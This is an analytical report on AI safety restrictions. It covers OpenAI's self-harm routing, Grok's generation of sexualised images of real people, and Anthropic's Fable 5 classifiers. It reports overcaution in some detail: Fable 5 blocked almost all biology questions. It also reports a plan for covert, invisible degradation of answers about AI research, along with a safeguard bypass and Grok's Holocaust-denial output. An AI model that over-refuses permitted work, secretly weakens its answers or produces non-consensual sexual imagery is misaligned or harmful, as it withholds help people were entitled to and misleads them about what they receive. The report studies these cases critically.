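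OpenAI chose the test conversations because its models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It counts any answer that doesn't fully meet its guidelines as unsatisfactory, so an unsatisfactory answer isn't necessarily dangerous.

None of these figures measures over-refusal, which could drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to. Weighing the downsides would require OpenAI to publish how many of the messages it routes come from people who aren't at risk, and how many adults its age system mistakes for minors.

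Evidence that the measures reduced harm would have to come from data on deaths, hospital visits or users' health over time. OpenAI introduced age prediction in the European Union a few weeks later than elsewhere, but that gap is too short for a comparison to detect a change in something as rare as suicide. The lawsuits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, don't show that the measures failed, because courts often hear about a death long after it happens.

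### Protection, and who pays for it

The measures mostly fit their stated purpose. OpenAI restricted conversations about self-harm because people had died after such conversations, and it reduced minors' exposure to sexual and violent material, as rules for films and games commonly do. Neither restriction favors a political view, and OpenAI tried to relax some of the limits for adults. The charge that safety was a pretext for controlling content is therefore weak here.

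The complaint that these limits burden adults is much stronger. It would justify narrower measures, such as a visible notice whenever another model answers, and a setting that lets verified adults keep the model they chose unless they show signs of immediate danger. OpenAI could also let people prove they are over 18 without giving anyone their name. These changes would probably reduce safety only slightly, although an adult who turned off routing while feeling well might need it later.

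OpenAI has a financial reason to be slow to loosen these limits. A family that loses a child can sue for a lot of money, while an adult who gets a stilted answer can do little more than cancel a subscription. A company with those incentives will tend to restrict too much, even if nobody there wants to control what adults read.

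## Grok's sexualised images and the reply that regulators wanted censorship

While OpenAI was adding limits to ChatGPT, Elon Musk's Grok was supposed to have fewer. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok on X, Musk's social network, to make sexualised images of real people, some of them children. When Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating, Musk replied that Britain was looking for an excuse for censorship. His reply is a weak objection to a ban on such images, but a stronger one to threats to block all of X and to a later restriction on what British adults may make with Grok.

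### A chatbot with fewer limits

Musk had accused Google of political programming over Gemini's historical pictures, and Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes the early Grok as an "anti-woke" novelty. Grok also came to allow more sexual content. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a press release that presented a "spicy mode" for Grok's video generator as expanding creative freedom. She also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

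A company can let its chatbot argue for any political view and still stop it from generating sexualised images of strangers.

Grok's account on X could alter a photograph at a user's request and post the result, so the same service made and published the image. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of sexualised images from 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

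Figures for how many images Grok made are estimates from samples. The research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2 percent of those people appeared to be 18 or younger. The group used Google's Gemini to judge ages, and it could misjudge them. A picture of an adult in minimal attire also isn't necessarily illegal. Most of that week came before Musk posted his bikini picture, so his post may have increased the number of such images but probably didn't start the trend.

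The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also extrapolated from a sample. It estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). Vergnolle cites the group for "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but an estimate from a sample can be too high as well as too low. The group classed about 65 percent of Grok's images as sexualised, which implies about 4.6 million images in total, and 23,000 is 0.5 percent of that. If the sample had contained 10,000 images, the estimate would depend on about 50 of them, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17,000 to 30,000. Even 17,000 would be more than 1,500 a day over those 11 days.

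### Ofcom's investigation and Musk's reply

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, remove it quickly, and take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing the worst kinds, including intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children. In a statement quoted in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), the regulator said that "Ofcom is not a censor" because it doesn't tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove.

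Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, if the company still does not comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images "disgusting" and "unlawful", and that ministers said restrictions on the whole platform were possible.

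Musk posted that the UK wanted "any excuse" for censorship, but X's own safety account warned of consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas in July, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children. Having sued a user over such images, xAI can't easily argue that objecting to them is a pretext for censorship.

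The European Commission also acted, ordering X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. In late January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

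Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes* lists further inquiries in Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Malaysia and California. Inquiries by so many authorities within a few months make it less likely that the images were only an excuse for censorship.

### What X and xAI restricted

By 15 January, X had said that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but continued its investigation. In February, it announced that its researchers would test Grok on X with their own accounts (Digital Policy Alert).

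Grok is also available as a separate app and website. Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made there because of gaps in the Online Safety Act. After discussions with Ofcom, xAI still blocked the app and website from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis.

The promised safeguards were unreliable. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cites an earlier Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. Biometric Update mentions reports from mid-April that Grok could still produce such content. Ofcom was therefore right not to close the case when X announced its changes.

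By October, SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it) had gone further in Britain, blocking everyone with a British internet address from using the separate service to make, view or share pornographic images. It had also stopped Grok's "companion" characters from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

### Investigations without a verdict

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had fined X over Grok's images.

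| Authority | What it is examining | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom | Whether X met its duties on illegal content | Open, with no findings as of its 14 October update |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks | Undecided on 3 December |
| French judges | Possible crimes, including complicity in distributing sexual images of children | In charge of the case since May |
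| Virginia and Oregon | Whether Grok's makers deliberately built weak safeguards | Lawsuits filed on 23 November |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator has set aside its questions about children's access to pornography on X because X fixed a fault in its age checks. The fault had little to do with Grok.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification marks, poor advertising records and restricting researchers' access to data. X wants a court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department supports X. The only other companies fined under the Digital Services Act are the online retailers Temu and AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

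This record doesn't fit well with the idea that regulators wanted an excuse to silence X. Ofcom could have claimed in January that the matter was urgent enough for a block, but it spent the next nine months gathering evidence and then narrowed its case. Caution about offending Washington might also explain some of the delay, at least in Brussels.

French prosecutors told American authorities in March that the controversy "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of Musk's companies, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. Musk did not attend an interview in April. The prosecutor then asked judges to place him under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

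The two American states similarly allege that Grok's makers kept safeguards weak to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. This comes from Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated summary of a Wired report, so the details need checking against the lawsuits. The images wronged the people in them whatever the motive, though a profit motive could make the companies' conduct worse.

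### The case for calling it censorship

Blocking X would cut off all its users in a country, and nearly everything they post is lawful, including their criticism of the government that wanted the block. A government could also get much of the same benefit just by threatening a block, since a company that fears losing a national market may start removing lawful posts to please officials. As a safeguard, the British law requires a court to find a block appropriate and proportionate, but ministers can threaten one without the court's permission.

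A block would also leave other tools available. 444 cites Institute for Strategic Dialogue research that found 181 websites for digitally undressing people, with a combined total of more than 40 million visitors a month. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU on the day an EU ban on such tools took effect in December, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. If officials pursue a famous critic and ignore the sites that specialise in this, people will reasonably suspect their motives.

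Regulators have so far pursued other companies as well as Musk's. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban the Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about undressing apps on their services. In September, Ofcom (2026) had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images. Grok also differed from a specialised website because it was part of a social network, where the victim's friends and colleagues might see the result.

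The French case gives critics a better argument, because it combines the sexual images with Grok's posts about the Holocaust and claims that X's algorithms are biased. Grok had falsely written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, which it later corrected. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. A law against false claims about history restricts speech in a way that a law against fake nudes does not, and American courts would almost certainly reject it. Someone can object to that part of the case and still want prosecutors to pursue the rest.

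### What each restriction reaches

Musk's reply could be made against any restriction, including one on sexual images of children. Whether it has merit depends on what the restriction stops besides the harm it is meant to prevent.

| Restriction | Lawful material it also stops | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sexual images of children | Practically none | Already illegal |
| No images of real people in revealing clothes | Pictures of oneself or consenting adults; some satire | On the separate Grok service since January |
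| No pornographic images for anyone in Britain | Images of invented adults | On the separate Grok service by October |
| No access to X | Almost everything people post there | Ministers raised it in January; it has not happened |

The first two restrictions are easy to defend. The images showed identifiable people who had not agreed to them, and much of the material was already illegal. In France, for example, spreading sexual deepfakes without consent carried up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Britain's duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025, so Ofcom did not create them for Musk.

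Restricting the image function also did not stop Grok from expressing opinions. In the Oversight Board's audit two months later, Grok 4 Fast never refused to criticise a leader.

The rule about revealing clothes stops some harmless pictures. Read literally, it would cover the bikini picture Musk shared of himself. A rule based on consent would be narrower, but an image generator can't easily check whether the person in a photograph has agreed. The clothing rule limits free speech only slightly, because someone who wants to mock a politician has many other ways to do it.

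The British block on pornography is harder to justify as a response to the January images. It covers pictures of people who don't exist, and it applies to adults as well as children. Ofcom says its purpose is to protect children, which age checks could do while leaving adults free to choose. SpaceXAI may have preferred a complete block because it is cheaper than age checks. It imposed the block after discussions with Ofcom, whose power over the service was partly unclear, so nobody had to defend the block's breadth in court. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that the Act can cover chatbots that produce pornography, so Ofcom may have had clearer authority here than over images of real people. If "censorship" means officials pressing a company to stop lawful expression, this is the closest example in the case, though pornography is very different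 from political opinion.

The new EU ban could raise the same problem on a larger scale. It took effect on 2 December and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the existing one against X. Companies must also build safeguards into AI systems before offering them in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444, therefore thinks the ban could reach ordinary image generators if users can predictably get such images from them and the safeguards are not adequate. If regulators interpret "adequate" very strictly, companies may refuse to edit any photograph of a person at the beach. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

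## Claude Fable 5: blocked biology questions and hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering most biology questions. It also planned to give some AI developers weaker answers without telling them. The biology blocks annoyed many people, but users could see them, and Anthropic had published some evidence of the danger. The hidden limits would have affected far fewer people, but they gave critics a better argument that AI safety work is fear-driven hype and a pretext for controlling content.

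### From the launch to the August update

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners as the successor to the Mythos Preview it had withheld in April, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. At launch, Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad.

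| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and sends most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 10 June | After protests, Anthropic says it will make its hidden limits on AI development visible |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
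| 7 August | Anthropic announces a narrower biology classifier |

The export controls came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the controls also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

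The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) calls this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported method, and admitted that it would also flag harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The stricter cybersecurity limits were therefore partly a result of the government's actions, while the biology limits were Anthropic's own decision.

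### How a request gets blocked

In Anthropic's own apps, a question to Fable 5 goes through the following steps.

1. Safety classifiers check the question and everything else the model reads in order to answer it, including files, stored notes and search results.
2. They look for four subjects: offensive hacking, dual-use biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model (distillation), and some work on building advanced language models.
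3. If no classifier flags anything, Fable 5 answers. The system can still stop the answer partway through.
4. If a classifier flags the request, an Opus model answers instead and a notice tells the user. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a file or web page can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing sensitive. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including biology requests, so a customer can be charged for a harmless question that was blocked by mistake.

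Many of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both a treatment and a weapon, for example), very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It wants to block the first two. If the classifier's boundary ran between dual-use and very likely harmless requests, a small error in the wrong direction would let a dangerous request through. Anthropic therefore also blocks the "very likely harmless" group, which it calls the safety margin. The margin also helps against people who disguise their requests, because a disguise that gets slightly past the boundary yields only an answer that is probably harmless.

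Anthropic gave Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to Opus 4.8 the day after the launch, but that Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared.

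To narrow the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework should now reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

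False positives can also fall because the company permits more. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributed the drop partly to letting users search for software flaws, though not build exploits for them. That part of the drop doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling attackers from defenders.

### What the blocks cost users

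Anthropic said at the launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom weren't asking about biology or hacking. If biology made up 2 percent of sessions and all of them triggered a fallback, they would add only 2 percentage points to the average, but biologists could hardly use the model for work.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects results from outside testers. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for sessions and for Terminal-Bench, a test of practical coding tasks.

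| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | All sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Anthropic | Attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

The outside tests use difficult technical problems, so they overstate the effect on an ordinary user. The Vals AI figure is probably the most informative of the five for a working scientist.

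Users of the apps still got an answer when Fable 5 was blocked. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When each refusal counted as a failure, the score fell to 55.56 percent and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference implies that Opus correctly answered about 74 of the blocked questions, so users lost very little on this test by getting its answers instead.

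People whose questions went to Opus 4.8 lost more on harder problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, gives Mythos 5 a score of 46.1 percent on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, compared with 40 percent for Opus 4.8. On HealthBench Professional, a health-care test, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9. A doctor whose question went to Opus in June still got help, but from a noticeably weaker assistant.

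Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist before leaving, complained that the model would no longer help people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier. He praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These complaints don't show how much research the blocks delayed, and scientists could still use Opus or a competitor's model. But Anthropic itself largely conceded the point in August, when it wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

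Some testers and customers also objected that Anthropic required everyone who used Fable 5, including businesses, to let it keep their questions and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic said it would not train models on this data and needed it to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to give Fable 5 its private questions on those terms. A company with confidential research might reasonably decline too, so the rule could keep people from using the model even if no classifier ever flagged them.

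### Why most blocked requests are harmless

An invented example shows why even a good classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. An update then cuts the false positives by 85 percent without missing any more harmful requests.

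| | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | about 7,490 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | about 2% | about 12% |

Before the update, the harmful share of blocked requests is 990 / (990 + 49,950), or about 1.9 percent. Even after the update, nearly nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. If only 10 in the million requests were harmful, the harmful share before the update would be about 0.02 percent.

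A large number of wrongly blocked questions is therefore not evidence that the company is lying about its reason. Nor does an update have to be safe just because a higher share of the blocked requests are harmful afterward. Suppose the narrower classifier caught only 95 percent of harmful requests. It would miss 50 of them instead of 10, yet about 11 percent of the blocked requests would be harmful, almost the same share as before. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement doesn't give the detection rate, which outsiders need as much as the 85 percent figure.

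The 85 percent figure is also a drop in all fallbacks, including some that Anthropic wanted, so it isn't quite the same as a drop in false positives. The two figures are close when nearly all blocked requests are harmless. In the example, cutting false positives by 85 percent reduces total blocks by 83 percent.

Before the update, the hypothetical classifier blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. Whether that is worth it depends on how much more help a would-be attacker would get from Fable 5 than from the Opus model that answers instead. Most people who ask a harmful question could never build a weapon, so blocking 990 harmful requests would prevent fewer than 990 attacks.

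### Whether the biology risk justified the blocks

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could kill on a large scale. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the first, as it has treated many earlier models. It judged that Mythos 5 falls short of the second, but called this judgement "much less clear" than before. Earlier models had narrow blocks on weapons questions, and Anthropic added the broad ones because it was no longer sure the narrow ones were enough.

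The best evidence for its worry comes from an exercise described in the *System Card*. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

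Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, two generalist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise cannot show how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, but close examination found critical gaps in every plan. Reviewers also found that the model invented citations and made overoptimistic plans, and Anthropic did not test its biological designs in a laboratory. The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 can speed up skilled people's planning, but it doesn't show that the plans would work.

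Anthropic ran or commissioned most of this research. Frightening results could make its model look powerful, but they also led the company to withhold its best product from biologists, who might have paid for it. So the incentives don't clearly favour exaggeration.

The best evidence against the worry is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

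| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Language models did not significantly improve results on the core tasks, though the difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The group with models got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

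This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. It counts against the claim, made at the time, that a determined amateur could make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. But it can't settle the question for Fable 5. The models tested were about a year older, and newer ones may not make the same errors with genetic sequences. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants were mostly undergraduates, while Anthropic is now more worried about teams that already have laboratory skills and money. In Anthropic's own chemistry exercises, the model gave more help to people who knew more.

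The trial also compared using language models with using none, whereas a person blocked by Fable 5 can still ask Opus. A more useful trial would give trained biologists either Fable 5 or Opus for a harmless task that requires similar skills. A large difference in their results would support the blocks on professional research, and no difference would mean the blocks achieve little.

In its August announcement, Anthropic cites American intelligence agencies' view that several states probably have chemical or biological weapons programmes. The classifiers are a weak defence against those states. The *System Card* acknowledges that a determined and highly sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's full biological abilities, for instance by stealing it. The classifiers probably matter more against smaller groups that have some expertise but couldn't steal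 a model.

This evidence justifies temporarily restricting virology and molecular design, since a mistake could kill a great many people, but it does not justify blocking schoolwork or a question about protein. Anthropic does not claim otherwise. It says it could either launch with a crude classifier or delay the model by weeks or months to build a better one.

That choice suited the company commercially, because the launch came just over a week after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. But it did biologists little extra harm, because they would still have been using Opus 4.8 in June if the company had delayed the release. A delay would also have made programmers and lawyers wait.

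### The limits that users would not see

Page 13 of the *System Card*, which was originally 319 pages long, disclosed another kind of restriction. Fable 5 would give worse answers when someone asked for help building advanced language models, including work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model on many computers at once. According to the passage reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

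Anthropic named three methods it might use. It could change the user's request before the model processed it. It could apply a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its output in a chosen way. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, extra training that adjusts only a small part of the model. With any of these methods, the user would see what looked like an ordinary answer from Fable 5.

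The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement did not mention the limits. The announcement listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to inform users of every fallback. A customer who read only the announcement would have assumed that every restriction came with a notice.

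The damage to trust is greater than the small percentage suggests. Any engineer who got a poor answer about training a model would have to wonder whether Fable 5 had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it, though most of these answers would have been unaltered. Researchers who measure what models can do would have had the same doubt about their results. A hidden limit can also waste more of a user's time than a refusal, because the user may build on a bad answer for days before finding the fault.

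Nathan Lambert, who works on AI models that anyone can download, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to block biology and hacking questions openly, though he found it frustrating. He objected that the company was misleading users about its limits on AI research, and asked why it had not used a visible classifier there too. He thought the inconsistency made the hidden limits look like an attempt to protect Anthropic's market position.

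Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, was more concerned that Anthropic would exempt itself. Goldman quotes his complaint that the company would let itself use its best model for advanced AI research and sabotage others who tried. He argued that progress would continue but that one company would hold more of the power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy greatly raised the standing of the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

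Anthropic argued that Fable 5 could speed up other developers, who might then build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through the model would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it. In his review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, for not helping other developers build frontier models, but he calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

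The day after the launch, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It promised to send such requests visibly to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. On 11 June it replaced the description in the *System Card*. Lambert welcomed the speed of the change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic has kept it, and its help page still lists "a narrow set" of such tasks that trigger a fallback.

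### Why the hidden limits helped both charges

The biology blocks were much too broad at first, but they were somewhat related to the danger Anthropic described, and users saw a notice. They also hurt the company, which lost the use of its best model in a whole scientific field and looked worse in some outside tests. A company looking for a pretext to gain an advantage would hardly choose that restriction.

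The limits on AI development restricted an activity that could produce competitors for Anthropic. This resembles regulatory capture, except that Anthropic could impose the rule without a regulator. Anthropic also had a less deceptive option in the visible fallbacks it was already using for other subjects, and it took only a day to decide to use them here.

Anthropic showed users a notice when it blocked requests about viruses, and it is hard to see why requests about AI chips needed more secrecy. Secrecy keeps people from learning that they need to rephrase a request, but that would be just as useful against someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Even the revised *System Card* calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. This probably refers to the ban in Anthropic's terms, but the phrase describes a commercial purpose better than a safety one.

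The hype charge gained support because outsiders could not easily check the danger. Anthropic had justified the limits by citing recent models' ability to speed up AI development. In the same document, it wrote that Mythos 5 "does not seem close" to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, and that the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. These statements are compatible, because a tool can usefully speed up research without doubling its pace. But the internal measurements of that speed-up are not public, whereas readers could examine the biology exercises and disagree with Anthropic's interpretation.

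The *System Card* also supports Howard's objection. It says that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively in their own research and engineering. If the danger is that AI is advancing too fast, it is odd for Anthropic to weaken the model for other developers while using it at full strength itself. Anthropic could reply that its own progress is safer because it takes more precautions. That may be true, but a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would make the same argument.

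Other facts fit a bad decision better than a plot. Anthropic described the policy in a public document, the limits were narrow by its own estimate, and it abandoned the secrecy after about a day of criticism. Ball said that the policy raised the standing of an argument, which doesn't mean that the argument is correct. A self-serving rule about AI development is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims about biology more carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

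### Who may use the model without the biology blocks

Anthropic is responding to scientists' complaints by lifting the biology limits for people it has checked. At the launch it promised access for a small number of researchers. In August, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government, while other biologists and chemists remained limited to Opus models. In September it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser limits on biology. IntuitionLabs describes this programme as invitation-only.

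Checking who is asking makes sense because a question's wording often doesn't reveal its purpose. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the same pathogen that the vaccine protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. A request from a vaccine laboratory looks nearly the same to a classifier as one from someone planning an attack, but the person's employer and published research help distinguish them. The check can still fail if a real scientist has bad intentions or someone steals an account.

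Critics object that a company gets to choose who may do science with the most capable tools. Neyshabur argues that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. An invitation-only programme tends to favour people the company already knows, and may pass over graduate students, small firms and independent researchers. The US government also has a say in the programme. In June it cut off users by nationality, and it could do so again for reasons that have little to do with a particular scientist.

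Anthropic also does its own biology research. At the launch, it reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 on 14 targets and found strong drug candidates for nine, which it was investigating. So it helps decide whether other drug researchers may use a tool from which it hopes to benefit directly. There is no evidence that it has turned anyone away for this reason, but it should not have the final say on access when it has a stake in the outcome.

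"Who may do science" is an exaggeration as long as scientists can use Opus, competing products and ordinary methods. It will be less of one if the best models become much more useful than the rest. Governments already control who may work with the most dangerous pathogens, generally under published rules. Anthropic could likewise publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline, explain refusals and let an outside body hear appeals. It could also report how many people applied and how many it accepted from each country and type of institution. Outsiders could then see whether it was screening for danger or mainly admitting large American laboratories.
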